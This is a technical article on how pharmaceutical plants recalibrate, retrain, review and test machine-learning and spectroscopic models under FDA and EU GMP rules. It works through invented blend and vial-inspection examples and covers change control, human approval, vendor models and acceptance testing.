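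Amgen tested this on a line of hamster cells that it had never grown in such a run before. The library started with 469 samples from two experiments on other cell lines, and each local model used 100 samples. The probe took a spectrum about every 15 minutes, while the analyser measured glucose as often as every six hours. The typical error was 13.83 when the library grew during the run and 68.86 when it stayed fixed. The paper gives no units for these figures, but the error was about five times as large with the fixed library.

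That ratio also shows how heavily the method relies on fresh measurements. Amgen didn't have to build a new training set, but the analyser still had to run throughout. The test covered one laboratory culture, and the paper gives no error for a conventional model on the same run, so it doesn't establish how much better the new method was. A year later, Tulsyan, Wang and colleagues extended the approach to cell counts and viability in *Automatic real‐time calibration, assessment, and maintenance of generic Raman models* (2020). They described the result as a fully autonomous platform that also assessed its own performance.

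Local models fail when the library contains nothing relevant, or when two spectra look alike for different chemical reasons. A wrong laboratory result can also do harm for as long as it stays in the library, and Amgen's rule forces the newest result into the next model whether or not it is correct.

Nobody could approve every model individually, because a two-week run with one spectrum every 15 minutes produces more than 1,300 of them. A reviewer can instead examine the selection rule, the fitting method and the contents of the library. If the software records which samples it used for each model, the reviewer can also reconstruct any single estimate. That record would also have to provide the traceability that Dahlgren and colleagues insist on for changes to a soft sensor.

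### Comparing the methods on the same cultures

*Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025) compared several of these methods for estimating glucose, lactate and ammonium from Raman spectra. Khuat, Peng and colleagues, from the University of Technology Sydney and the drug maker CSL, had more than 600 samples from 34 past runs, and staff took new reference measurements twice a day.

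Two of the methods, recursive partial least squares and online support vector regression, started from a single past run of about 30 samples and updated after each new measurement. Online support vector regression can fit curved relationships. A third method built local models from the 30 most similar samples in the library. The fourth refitted a model on all 34 runs plus the new data. Each model estimated a sample before the researchers used that sample to update it, which makes the comparison fair.

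The first test used familiar nutrients, but a feeding mistake had raised glucose to about four times its normal level. The refitted model did best on glucose and lactate. Updating cut the average error, as a percentage of the range of true values, from 7.02% to 1.98% for glucose and from 3.91% to 2.60% for lactate.

The second test used new nutrients and a new feeding plan. These are the results for one of its two cell lines, without and with updates:

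| Method | Glucose error (%) | Lactate error (%) | Ammonium error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive partial least squares | 11.60 → 6.40 | 22.60 → 2.49 | 30.67 → 4.57 |
| Online support vector regression | 9.41 → 5.06 | 47.17 → 3.69 | 60.88 → 7.90 |
| Local models | 18.18 → 5.46 | 34.98 → 2.20 | 32.77 → 3.95 |
| Refitting on all runs | 20.78 → 7.21 | 20.05 → 3.47 | 37.35 → 4.19 |

Without updates, all four methods estimated ammonium less accurately than a constant guess at the run's average. With updates, the refitted model became the least accurate for glucose. Khuat and colleagues explain that a few new results had little effect against hundreds of old ones, the same problem that the weight w addresses. They also averaged the outputs of all four methods, which gave errors of 4.00%, 3.36% and 7.56% on the other cell line, lower than any single method. But a reviewer would then have four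 changing models to examine instead of one.

The study covered three runs, and Khuat and colleagues say the methods still need testing in large bioreactors. They argue that bad reference data are a minor worry because trained operators verify the measurements. That is reasonable for a well-run laboratory, but a method that learns from 30 samples has little protection against an error the operators miss.

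The same group's larger benchmark, *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025), used CSL's runs, a simulated penicillin plant and AstraZeneca's records of 106 cultures. Ordinary training on past data worked well when runs resembled one another, but local and online models did better when a run had no close precedent. Peng and colleagues note that production-scale runs are usually similar because a plant keeps to a fixed range of settings. The large improvements in the table therefore come from conditions more typical of process development. A commercial plant should expect smaller gains from constant updating, unless it has just made a major change.

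Overfitting is a persistent problem because a model has many inputs and few laboratory results to fit. Each of CSL's spectra contains 3,325 values, but a two-week run yields only 14 to 28 laboratory results. Peng and colleagues suggest combining the Raman estimate with earlier laboratory results from the same run, because a single spectrum contains no information about the recent trend.

### Retraining a neural network

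Retraining is the most laborious method, and it applies to neural networks such as those that inspect filled vials. Suppose a plant changes its glass supplier and the network starts rejecting good vials because the new glass reflects light differently. An offset cannot fix this because the fault lies in how the network processes the image. To retrain the network, the plant has to collect new images and have experts label each vial as good or defective.

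Training compares the network's stated probability p with the expert's label o (1 for a defect, 0 for none), often using this measure of error:

loss = −o ln p − (1 − o) ln(1 − p)

If the model gives a vial a 90% probability of being defective, the loss is 0.11 if the vial is defective and 2.30 if it is sound. The software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole image set. Full retraining can change all of the network's parameters, of which there may be millions.

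Data scientists can limit the change by freezing the early layers, which detect general features such as edges, and retraining only the last ones. This requires fewer new images and is a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another. *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use transfer learning to adapt models from one spectrometer to another. It also reports that foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, are much less mature in that field.

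Careless retraining mainly harms a network's ability to detect rare defects. If the new images contain plenty of scratches but no cracks, the updates can overwrite the parameters that the network used to detect cracks. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix old images with the new ones, so the plant has to keep the old images. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. For example, if 5 images in a set of 10,000 show cracks, a network that misses all five can still be 99.95% accurate.

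A reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the parameters. Two networks trained on identical images can differ in every parameter and still perform equally well, because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order. The reviewer can examine the images, the experts' labels, the training settings and the software version. Judging the new network also requires running it and the old one on images that neither was trained on, and comparing their results for each type of defect.

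## Why a person decides whether to recalibrate

Software can calculate most corrections in seconds, so a plant could let it apply them too. There are three main reasons to have a person decide instead. An unexpected reading may come from a faulty process rather than a faulty model. A bad correction can affect millions of tablets before anyone notices. And the law makes particular people responsible for what the plant produces. The need to diagnose the cause of the reading is the strongest reason. The legal reason is valid, but it allows more automation than it first appears to.

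### Telling a faulty model from a faulty process

Suppose the blend model in the worked example is accurate, but the scale under the drug feeder has drifted. (All the figures are invented.) The feeder records the right amount of drug but delivers too little, so the true content of the blend falls to 97%, which the model reports correctly.

Suppose that software recalibrates the model automatically and its designers assumed the process would stay on target. The software finds that the average reading is 3 points below 100, so it adds 3 points. The operator's screen shows 100 again, while the blend still contains 97%.

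That blend is within its limits, but the plant may no longer be warned if the drug content keeps falling. If the feeder slips further and the content falls to 94%, the model will read about 97 and the blend will pass about 98 times in 100, compared with one time in six before the correction. A slow decline might never show in the readings. If the feeder lost half a point a week and the software corrected the model weekly, the blend would go from 100% to below 95% in under eleven weeks, while the average reading stayed between 99.5 and 100. T² and Q would probably stay low, because the training data included blends with slightly less drug.

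The mistake arises because the gap between a reading and the target has two parts:

estimate − target = (true content − target) + (estimate − true content)

The first bracket is the error in the process and the second is the error in the model, but the sensor gives only their sum. A gap of −3 could mean that the process is 3 points low, that the model reads 3 points low, or that the process is 5 points low and the model reads 2 points high.

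A laboratory result can distinguish model error from a process problem. In the feeder example, the laboratory also measures 97%, so the model's error is zero and correcting it to laboratory values would change nothing. The 3-point gap comes from the process, and someone should inspect the feeder.

This works only if the laboratory results are good enough. Three results with an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way would barely distinguish a 3-point model error from no error.

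Taking more samples doesn't help if they all share the same error. If the laboratory's reference standard contains 3% less drug than its label states, every assay comes out about 3% too high, and the 97% blend tests at 100%. Ten such results would give a t of about −9.5, far outside the limits of ±2.26. Software that corrects to laboratory values would make the original mistake of adding 3 points, this time with strong statistical support. Repeating the assays with the same standard would give the same wrong answer.

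Timing can cause the same error. If the software pairs a laboratory result from before the feeder slipped with a sensor reading from afterwards, a sound model will appear to read 3 points low.

The process expert therefore needs evidence that depends on neither the sensor nor the laboratory. In the main example, the model began reading 1.5 points above the laboratory when the plant started using filler from a second supplier. Suppose the model's readings average 101.5%, the laboratory results average 100%, and the feeder weights also give 100%. If the feeder scale had slipped or the laboratory's standard were bad, the weights and the laboratory results would probably disagree, so the model is the most likely source of the error.

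But the new filler could have changed the process too. Powders with different grain sizes can separate as they flow, so the powder passing the sensor might really contain more drug than the rest. The expert asks the laboratory to test tablets from several points in the run. The tablets' drug content varies no more than usual, so the expert requests a recalibration.

### How far a rule could go

Much of that reasoning amounts to comparing the feeder weights, the model and the laboratory results, and suspecting whichever disagrees with the other two. The table applies this rule to five invented faults.

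| Actual fault | Feeder weights (%) | Model (%) | Laboratory (%) | Suspect under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder scale has slipped | 100 | 97 | 97 | Feeder |
| New filler changes the spectrum | 100 | 101.5 | 100 | Model |
| Laboratory standard is weak | 100 | 100 | 103 | Laboratory |
| Scale has slipped and standard is weak | 100 | 97 | 100 | Model (wrong) |
| New filler separates near the sensor | 100 | 101.5 | 100 | Model (wrong) |

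The rule gets the first three right, and software could apply it at any hour. This is a serious objection to the argument that a person is needed for diagnosis. On a line with accurate feeders and a reliable laboratory, a person may add little when diagnosing an ordinary offset.

The case in the fourth row requires two faults at once, which should be rare. The last row is more worrying because its numbers are the same as the second row's, so no rule that uses only these three measurements can tell the two cases apart. A person can do so by considering separation and ordering another test, although people also overlook causes.

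The FDA has a similar concern about models that don't examine the material at all. In January 2025 it issued *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110*, a draft guidance on the rule that requires manufacturers to check materials during production. The agency's example is a model that assumes a continuous mixer mixes uniformly. If powder clumps on the mixer's walls, the mixing is no longer uniform, but the model can't detect this.

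The FDA wrote that it knew of no process model whose assumptions had been shown to hold throughout routine production and that gave the manufacturer a way to detect when they failed. It concluded that relying solely on current process models would not satisfy the rule. Manufacturers could combine a model with tests or monitoring, which the agency said would also help them maintain the model.

The draft permits the near-infrared model in the worked example because it accepts measurements by a sensor in the production line as a form of testing. It would rule out a strategy that predicted the blend's drug content from a mixing model alone, with no check on the material or the process.

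*Advanced manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that three industry groups objected, all arguing that process models alone could be enough. The groups were PhRMA, which represents drug companies; BIO, which represents biotechnology companies; and ISPE. PhRMA saw a contradiction with international guidelines that credit such models with "superior assurance of product quality". BIO wanted the FDA to replace what it read as a categorical exclusion with an approach based on science and risk. ISPE asked the agency to remove or substantially revise the passage because it feared the passage would hold back new control methods well beyond continuous manufacturing.

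The groups' objection about breadth has some merit. The FDA hasn't yet seen an adequate model, but that is a better reason to demand proof from each company than to exclude them all. However, in the draft the FDA refers to "current" models and invites companies with alternatives to contact it. None of the objections that Eglovitch reports includes an example of a model that meets the FDA's two conditions. The feeder example also supports the agency's position, because a model that relied on the slipped scale would keep predicting 100% while the blend fell to 97%.

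### How far a bad correction can spread

A bad correction affects every reading until someone finds it, whereas an operator who misjudges one sample may affect one batch. If the invented line made 100,000 tablets an hour, day and night, it would make 16.8 million in the week between two laboratory comparisons, enough to supply 280,000 patients for a month at two tablets a day.

Errors that involve rare defects can last much longer. Suppose retraining leaves an inspection network unable to detect cracks, and 5 in every 10,000 vials are cracked. If an inspector re-examines 200 vials that the network accepted, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including a cracked one. The inspector would need to examine about 6,000 vials to raise that chance to 95%.

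Whether the error reaches patients depends on the checks that come after the model. A laboratory test on the finished tablets would probably catch a batch at 94%, so the plant would lose the batch but patients wouldn't receive it. This protection is weaker under real-time release testing, in which a regulator allows measurements made during production to replace some tests on the finished product. The same model might then be both the control on the line and part of the final check.

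The best reply is that waiting for approval also does harm, because the plant's staff already know the model is wrong. If an update took as long as Vertex's, the invented line would keep passing most 94% blends for a month or more. For this fault, an automatic offset correction based on the ten laboratory results would probably stop most of them on the first day, which is clearly better than leaving the model alone for a month.

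The plant can instead stop relying on the model and go back to manual testing, although Merck's experience suggests that this may loosen control. Or the quality unit could raise the lowest acceptable reading from 95 to 97.2, because the offset is probably no more than 2.2 points. Even with an offset of 2.2, a 94% blend would then pass only about one time in six, as it did when the model was new. But with an offset of 1.5, the plant would throw away about one in ten good blends at 97%.

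A mistake in this temporary measure wastes material but doesn't let more bad blends through. The quality unit can therefore approve it quickly, and staff can take more time over the permanent correction. Losses from delay are a good reason to plan such measures in advance, but a weaker reason to remove the person from the decision, except at plants where every fallback is slow or unsafe.

### Who answers for the change

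US law makes the quality unit responsible for "approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications impacting on" a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity (21 CFR 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, eCFR). The section doesn't mention models, but recalibration fits it reasonably well because the model's parameters help determine which blends pass. Tina Kiang, who directs the FDA's division for regulations and guidance on drug quality, took a similar position on AI in general at a conference reported in January 2026. "Ultimately, decisions are made by people," she said, adding that the quality unit controls how a plant uses AI and its output (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*).

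The FDA applied the same section to AI in the warning letter mentioned earlier, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), dated 2 April. Purolea, a small Michigan manufacturer that sold homeopathic products, had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and had not properly reviewed these documents. Investigators told the company that it should have validated its process before distributing the products. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

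Purolea's use of AI was one of many failings. Investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It has since stopped production. The FDA wrote that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with GMP work, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

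The FDA's warning letter to Purolea supports human approval of a recalibration only by analogy, because it did not concern recalibration or any model that measures a product. It matters mainly for its subject, since earlier AI-related warning letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). The letter's demand for human review of "any output" can't sensibly extend to every sensor reading, since the hypothetical sensor produces 2,880 a day, but a new model version is closer to the specifications and procedures that Purolea failed to review.

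In the European Union, the Qualified Person certifies that each batch complies with GMP and with the product's marketing authorisation. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires the Qualified Person to ensure that manufacturing and testing processes "remain in the validated state" and that someone has evaluated the impact of any change. The Qualified Person may delegate both tasks to trained staff or outside parties. The duties they must see to personally are narrower, such as making sure the certification is entered in a register.

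If software changed the model halfway through a batch, the Qualified Person would need evidence that the change was sound before certifying that batch, although Annex 16 doesn't require them to approve each recalibration. Annex 16 also covers unexpected deviations, which could include a period when the model measured the blend incorrectly. The Qualified Person may still certify the batch if it meets its registered specifications, staff have investigated the deviation thoroughly, and they have assessed the risk and found that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

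### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers human oversight, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. A model that estimates the drug content of a powder will not normally be one.

A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through the product it belongs to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. That product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission treats the list as exhaustive. It includes laws on medical devices, lifts and machinery, but not the EU's medicines directive.

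The other way is through use in a field listed in Annex III, and drug manufacturing isn't one of them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the listed fields include employment, education and access to essential services.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. A wrong drug content could endanger health, but the blend model would stay outside the high-risk category because the medicine it helps to make isn't a product listed in Annex I.

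A model in a drug factory could still qualify as high-risk for another reason, such as being a safety component of a lift. The amended Act applies the high-risk obligations, including human oversight, from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2028 to systems that qualify through a product. For machinery, the European Union will instead write equivalent requirements into its machinery law, also by 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use when the obligations begin is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A manufacturer with such a system would have to consider whether a recalibration was a significant design change.

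### Accountability without approving every change

For most models on a drug line, the legal case for human approval rests on GMP. GMP makes people answerable for changes, but they don't always have to approve each one as it happens. Under the FDA's draft guidance on 21 CFR 211.110, minor adjustments to equipment and processes typically don't need further approval from the quality unit if they stay within scientifically justified limits that the unit approved in advance, and if the unit reviews the production data before accepting or rejecting the batch.

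Defenders of automatic recalibration could ask for the same treatment, and the dispute over dynamic models is partly about whether regulators should grant it. The comparison is imperfect, though. A sound model can reveal how a wrong machine setting affects the blend, but if the model's own parameters are wrong, the production data that the quality unit reviews will be wrong too, unless they include measurements that don't depend on the model.

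## The review inside the company, from request to release

A recalibration goes through change control like any other change to a validated process, but European rules leave most of the procedure to the manufacturer. The rules now in force for GMP software, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), cover changes in a single sentence, which allows a company to change a computerised system only in a controlled manner and by a defined procedure. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025) say that the procedure for retraining a model should include a written reason, an assessment of the effects, validation, and approval before anyone uses the new version.

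Two drafts would add detail. Draft Annex 22 covers the model, and PIC/S's proposed revision of the 2011 *Annex 11* covers the software around it. According to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), the revision strengthens the controls on suppliers and audit trails, among other things. By mid-November 2026, PIC/S had not announced that it had adopted either text. ISPE (2025) also publishes a non-binding, 290-page guide to AI in regulated work as part of its GAMP series on computerised systems.

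### Making the request

In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the process expert asks for the recalibration. The request includes the ten pairs of results in which the model reads 1.5 points high on average, the repeated assays, the spectrometer check and the tablet tests. The quality unit numbers the request and can send it back if the evidence doesn't show whether the model or the process is at fault. A rejected request stays on file so that a later reviewer can see that someone suspected the model.

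In clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22, PIC/S wants companies to document and evaluate any change to the model, the system or the process, including changes to physical objects that the model uses as input. The powder is such an object, so the plant should have considered a retest before it opened the second supplier's filler. Either nobody did, or someone wrongly decided that the model didn't need one. The quality unit opens a separate investigation into this, because otherwise the next new supplier could cause the same fault.

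Monitoring could also have prompted the request. In Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, two leaders of the ISPE guide explain that a shift in the input data may be enough to start change management. In the example, the daily average of Q had been high for nine days before anyone acted on it.

The expert also has to revise the description of the model's intended use. Clause 3.1 of draft Annex 22 requires a detailed description of the model's task, the common and rare variations in its inputs, its limitations, and any erroneous or biased inputs it might receive. The company must approve this description before acceptance testing begins. The blend model's description covers only the first supplier's filler, so a test based on it would miss the material that caused the problem.

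According to Pharmaceutical Online, after one company's incident classifier failed at a packaging site, the company began requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in the training data.

### Checking batches and other models

The plant has made six batches with the new filler, and two have already left the site. Checking whether they are sound is more urgent than correcting the model. The data scientist retrieves the 25,920 readings the sensor stored over the nine days. Since the offset could be as large as 2.2 points, any reading below 97.2 might have come from a blend below 95%.

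There are 31 such readings, about as many as ordinary variation in the blend and the model's usual error would produce by chance. None are consecutive, whereas a blend that stayed low for several minutes would probably have produced a cluster. The laboratory tests tablets pressed at the times of the lowest readings and finds them within limits. The quality unit can refuse to release the other four batches until those results arrive. The record includes the list of batches, the readings, the laboratory results and the reasoning, which a Qualified Person in the European Union would need before certifying the batches.

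The plant also has a model that predicts how fast the tablets dissolve, using the blend model's estimate as one input. This second model was trained on laboratory values, so the correction should improve its predictions. If it had been trained on the uncorrected readings, the correction would make its predictions worse. The person responsible for the second model has to establish which data it was trained on and can object to the change.

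To find such connections, the plant needs an up-to-date list of its systems. The European Commission has required one since 2011, along with a description of data flows and interfaces for critical systems. In its comments on the draft revision, ISPE objects that the list is no longer required. It argues that without one, a company could not easily confirm that it had validated everything. Reviewers would also find it harder to trace the effects of a change.

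### Keep running, fall back or stop

The plant can keep using the old model with a tighter limit, switch to laboratory testing, or stop the line. In the example, a shift supervisor may stop the line at any time, but only the quality unit can let it run under changed conditions. The unit needs to see how large the fault could be and whether the proposed fallback would catch a bad blend.

It chooses the temporary limit described earlier, which raises the lowest acceptable reading from 95 to 97.2. The record includes the reason and an expiry date, because a temporary limit without one can easily become permanent.

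If the error changed from hour to hour, no fixed limit would be reliable, and the quality unit would have to order laboratory testing or keep the line stopped. Laboratory testing works only if the plant has prepared for it. The 2011 Annex 11 requires companies to arrange an alternative, such as a manual system, in case a system that supports a critical process breaks down. They must document and test the arrangement, and be able to start it within a time that suits the risk. The same preparation is sensible for a model that reads 1.5 points high, even though it hasn't exactly broken down.

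The draft revision has no section on business continuity. Its disaster recovery clause covers damage to data centres, computers, infrastructure and data, so it is little help to a plant whose software is still running but producing wrong results.

### Building the new version and deciding whether to retest it

The data scientist proposes which data to use. The process expert can reject samples that don't represent normal production, and the quality unit can reject exclusions that have no stated reason. For the 1.5-point correction, the record lists all ten pairs and the calculation. The data scientist prepares the new version on a separate computer, so the model on the line stays unchanged.

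The company then decides whether to retest the model. Clause 10.1 requires it to evaluate whether the model needs a new test after a change and to fully justify any decision not to test. Testing is therefore the default, and anyone who wants to skip it has to write down a justification that an inspector can later examine. PIC/S doesn't define what counts as a full justification.

The plant needs new samples that contain the second supplier's filler to check that 1.5 is the right number to subtract. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the model responds to a spectrum, but the constant could still be wrong. The plant can't use the original test results to check this, because all those samples contained the first supplier's filler. On them, the corrected model would read 1.5 points low, and its typical error would rise from 1 point to √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8.

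The draft revision of Annex 11 also says that a significant change that may affect product quality should lead to renewed validation, and this correction alters which blends pass. The plant could easily justify not retesting if it had changed only the colour of the operator's display and could show that the model file was identical.

### Approval and release

The quality unit now reviews the whole record, including the test report and the limits the team set before the test. It can approve the new version, reject it or ask for more evidence. Regulatory staff must also determine whether a medicines authority has to agree before release.

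Under clause 2.1 of draft Annex 22, everyone involved, including consultants, should have adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and a suitable level of access. A reviewer in the quality unit needs to understand why ten samples leave an uncertainty of 0.7 points either way, but doesn't need to be able to build the model. If nobody in the unit can follow that reasoning, the data scientist has in effect approved their own work.

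The draft revision of Annex 11 also allows conditional approval. A company may start using a system that has missed some acceptance criteria if it documents why the shortcomings won't affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. This might cover an unfinished user manual, but almost certainly not an error above the agreed limit in a model that decides which blends pass.

An IT administrator installs the approved version between two batches, so that no batch contains readings from both the old and new versions. The data scientist can't do it, because under the draft revision people who carry out GMP work shouldn't have administrator rights. Clause 10.2 of draft Annex 22 then requires configuration control (keeping the tested version as a fixed reference) and effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. One such measure is a checksum, a short code that software calculates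 from a file. If even one parameter changes, the checksum almost certainly will too. The plant compares the checksum of the installed file with that of the tested file before every batch.

The installation also leaves an entry in the audit trail, the automatic log of changes. Under the 2011 text, companies need only consider building such a log, based on a risk assessment. Under the PIC/S revision, systems in which users can change data or settings should have one, and nobody should be able to edit it. Each entry should give the user, the time, the old and new values and the reason. Someone who wasn't involved in the work should review the log, normally before the company releases the batch.

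Investigating a complaint about tablets made a year earlier requires more than a log of changes. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the ISPE guide, recommends recording which model version was active and which decisions it prompted. The article concerns models that update themselves, but a static model with several versions needs the same record. The guide's leaders write in Bioprocess Online that a company should be able to trace inputs, model and outputs even after it has retired the model.

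### The watch period and going back

After release, the process expert monitors the new version more closely than usual for four weeks. The correction is based on ten samples, so it could be off by up to 0.7 points. A weekly test on ten more samples would miss an error of that size about half the time, so the plant takes twenty a week, which reduces the chance of missing it to about one in six. After four weeks, the quality unit closes the change or extends the monitoring.

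Restoring version 1.0 alone would bring back the old fault, so a rollback in this case has to combine it with the 97.2 limit. The quality unit approves in advance both that combination and the result that would trigger the rollback, so a supervisor can act at night without finding someone to sign. The unit reviews the rollback the next working day.

The correction would also be wrong if the plant returned to the first supplier's filler. The record therefore has to link each version to a filler, and staff need to check the filler before they start a batch.

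The finished record for the correction fits on one page:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request, day 0 | Process expert: model reads 1.5 points above the laboratory (95% interval 0.8 to 2.2) since the change of filler |
| Change | b₀ from 12.4 to 10.9, other parameters as before; version 1.0 becomes 1.1 |
| Intended use | Blends with the second supplier's filler only |
| Batches already made | Six; 31 isolated readings below 97.2; tablets within limits |
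| Other models | Dissolution model: its owner has no objection |
| Temporary measure, day 0 | Version 1.0 with a lower limit of 97.2, until release or day 14 |
| Data for the correction | Ten pairs, no exclusions |
| Retest, days 1 to 5 | Necessary; new samples with the second supplier's filler; report attached |
| Regulatory check | Regulatory staff, before release |
| Approval, day 6 | Quality unit |
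| Release, day 7 | IT administrator, between batches; checksum matches the tested file |
| Watch period | Twenty samples a week for four weeks |
| Rollback | Version 1.0 with the 97.2 limit, if the weekly test shows an offset |

### The same record for a full retrain

When the inspection network rejects good vials made of a new supplier's glass and needs retraining, the record keeps the same headings, but few entries fit on one line. The record identifies the network by its checksum rather than by a list of parameters, and refers to the stored images, the experts' labels, the training settings and the software version. The process expert can refuse the labels if the experts disagreed too often about what counts as a defect.

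False rejections waste good vials but don't endanger patients. However, glass that reflects light differently might also hide cracks, so the batches already made may not be safe. Before relying on the old network as a fallback, the quality unit should have people re-examine vials that the network accepted. If they find no defects, the plant can return to the old network at any time and lose only money.

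A watch period is much less informative here, because cracks are so rare that inspectors would have to re-examine thousands of accepted vials to be reasonably sure of finding one. Reviewers therefore need nearly all the evidence about rare defects before release, and they should spend most of their time on the test.

### When a vendor owns the model

Many manufacturers would not retrain such a network themselves. Roche's inspection system, for example, uses networks trained by the equipment vendor's experts. The manufacturer still has to review the change, because clause 2.2 of draft Annex 22 requires it to have and review the documentation whether its own staff or a supplier trained and tested the model. The draft revision of Annex 11 adds that the manufacturer must be able to explain a vendor's documents from its own site, with the vendor's help if necessary, and must check that they apply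 to the version it uses.

Teams often underestimate supplier responsibilities, among other things, when they concentrate on whether a model works, according to Arif Azad, Pfizer's director of engineering validation, in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025), in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, name unclear responsibilities between companies and suppliers as one of the recurring problems that prompted the ISPE guide. The guide gives advice on assessing and monitoring suppliers.

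When the vendor offers a new version of the vial network, the manufacturer opens its own change record and asks what has changed, which kinds of glass and defects the training images covered, and how often the new version missed each kind of defect. The vendor may refuse to share images that belong to other customers. Clause 2.2 doesn't specify how much of the training data the manufacturer must see, so a good description might be enough. The manufacturer can make up for some of what it can't see by running its own vials through both versions. If the vendor won't provide adequate documents, the manufacturer can't meet the clause and should keep the model out of critical work.

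The contract largely determines whether the manufacturer can refuse a new version of the model. The 2011 text already requires a formal agreement that states the supplier's responsibilities, and it treats a company's own IT department the same way. Under the draft revision, a contract with a service provider should also settle how the provider releases new versions and whether the manufacturer can test them first. But a manufacturer that can test a new version may still be unable to refuse it. For example, a vendor that runs the model on its own servers could allow two weeks for testing and then switch every customer. Manufacturers should therefore negotiate the right to stay on the old version until their quality unit has approved the new one.

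Vendors sometimes maintain systems remotely, so they could change a model without telling the manufacturer. The checksum comparison before each batch would reveal such a change if the model file is on the manufacturer's computer. If the vendor hosts the model, the manufacturer could run the same stored images through it every day and compare the outputs with earlier ones.

### How much review, and how long it takes

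The depth of review should depend on what could go wrong, and the size of the change is a poor measure of that risk. The blend correction alters a single number, but that number affects which tablets reach patients. Retraining a model that predicts when a pump will need service may alter thousands of parameters, but a brief review may be enough if the plant also services the pump on a fixed schedule. Azad, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, also says that control and documentation should match the risk to patients and product, with lighter controls for a tool that only organises information. Draft Annex 22 also ties the effort to risk.

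The weakness of this approach is that teams can classify one change after another as minor. Three offset corrections of 1.5, 1 and 1.2 points might each look reasonable, but together they shift the model's predictions by 3.7 points, which suggests an underlying fault. The draft revision of Annex 11 would have companies assess the combined effect of multiple changes at periodic reviews. The blend model's record should also show the running total, so that the person reviewing the third correction sees it before approving the change.

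The main complaint about change control is that it takes too long. Müller and colleagues describe a line that moulds plastic syringes, where the raw materials vary and the machine behaves slightly differently in its sixtieth month than in its first. If review is slow on such a line, corrections may always lag behind the process. If a model's offset grew by 0.25 points a week, a correction that took eight weeks would be 2 points out of date on release.

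Vertex's updates can take up to two months. Much of that time probably goes into laboratory work and data analysis, so dropping the requirement for the quality unit's signature might save only a few days.

Preparation can save more time. In the invented example, the temporary limit takes effect on the first day and the correction a week later, mainly because the plant already has a form for offset corrections and a laboratory that can test extra samples at short notice. PIC/S evidently considers speed compatible with control, since its draft revision says that companies might have to install patches for critical security flaws immediately. A recalibration will usually need more evidence than a security patch, though, because a patch isn't supposed to alter a measurement. On the line with the growing offset, a one-week review would leave the correction a quarter of a point behind, which the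 blend model could tolerate. If the offset grew by a point a day, a week would be far too slow, and the plant would do better to stop using the model until it had found the cause.

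## Testing the recalibrated model before it is approved

The plant in the worked example spends five days testing version 1.1 of its blend model, and the quality unit relies mainly on that test when it decides whether to release the version. (The example and its figures are invented.) A pass means little unless a bad version would probably have failed. Whether it would have failed depends on who set the limits and when, how many samples the plant tested, and whether those samples had already been used to build the model. Repeated recalibration makes it hard to keep unused samples for testing, because reference samples are scarce and the data scientist also wants them for training.

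PIC/S covers this test in clauses 4 to 9 of draft Annex 22. The European Medicines Agency was still gathering expert opinion on the text at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026.

### Limits chosen before the test

Under clause 4.2, the company approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could choose a limit that the model already meets. Clause 7.2 adds a test plan, also approved in advance, which explains how staff will run the test and calculate each measure. If the model misses a limit, or if staff leave out some of the test data, clause 7.3 requires the company to investigate and fully justify the failure or omission.

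For version 1.1, the process expert requires the remaining offset to be less than 1 point in either direction. With an offset of exactly 1 point, a 94% blend would pass half the time, compared with one time in six when the model was new. The expert accepts this risk for now because, after release, the plant will take twenty samples a week, which will narrow the uncertainty.

Checking only whether version 1.1's results differ significantly from the laboratory's would be a mistake, because the fewer blends the plant tests, the easier the check is to pass. Suppose the plant tested three blends and the model read 1.5 points high on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The recalibration was meant to remove this error, but t would be only 2.6, well below the critical value of 4.3 for three samples, so the model would pass.

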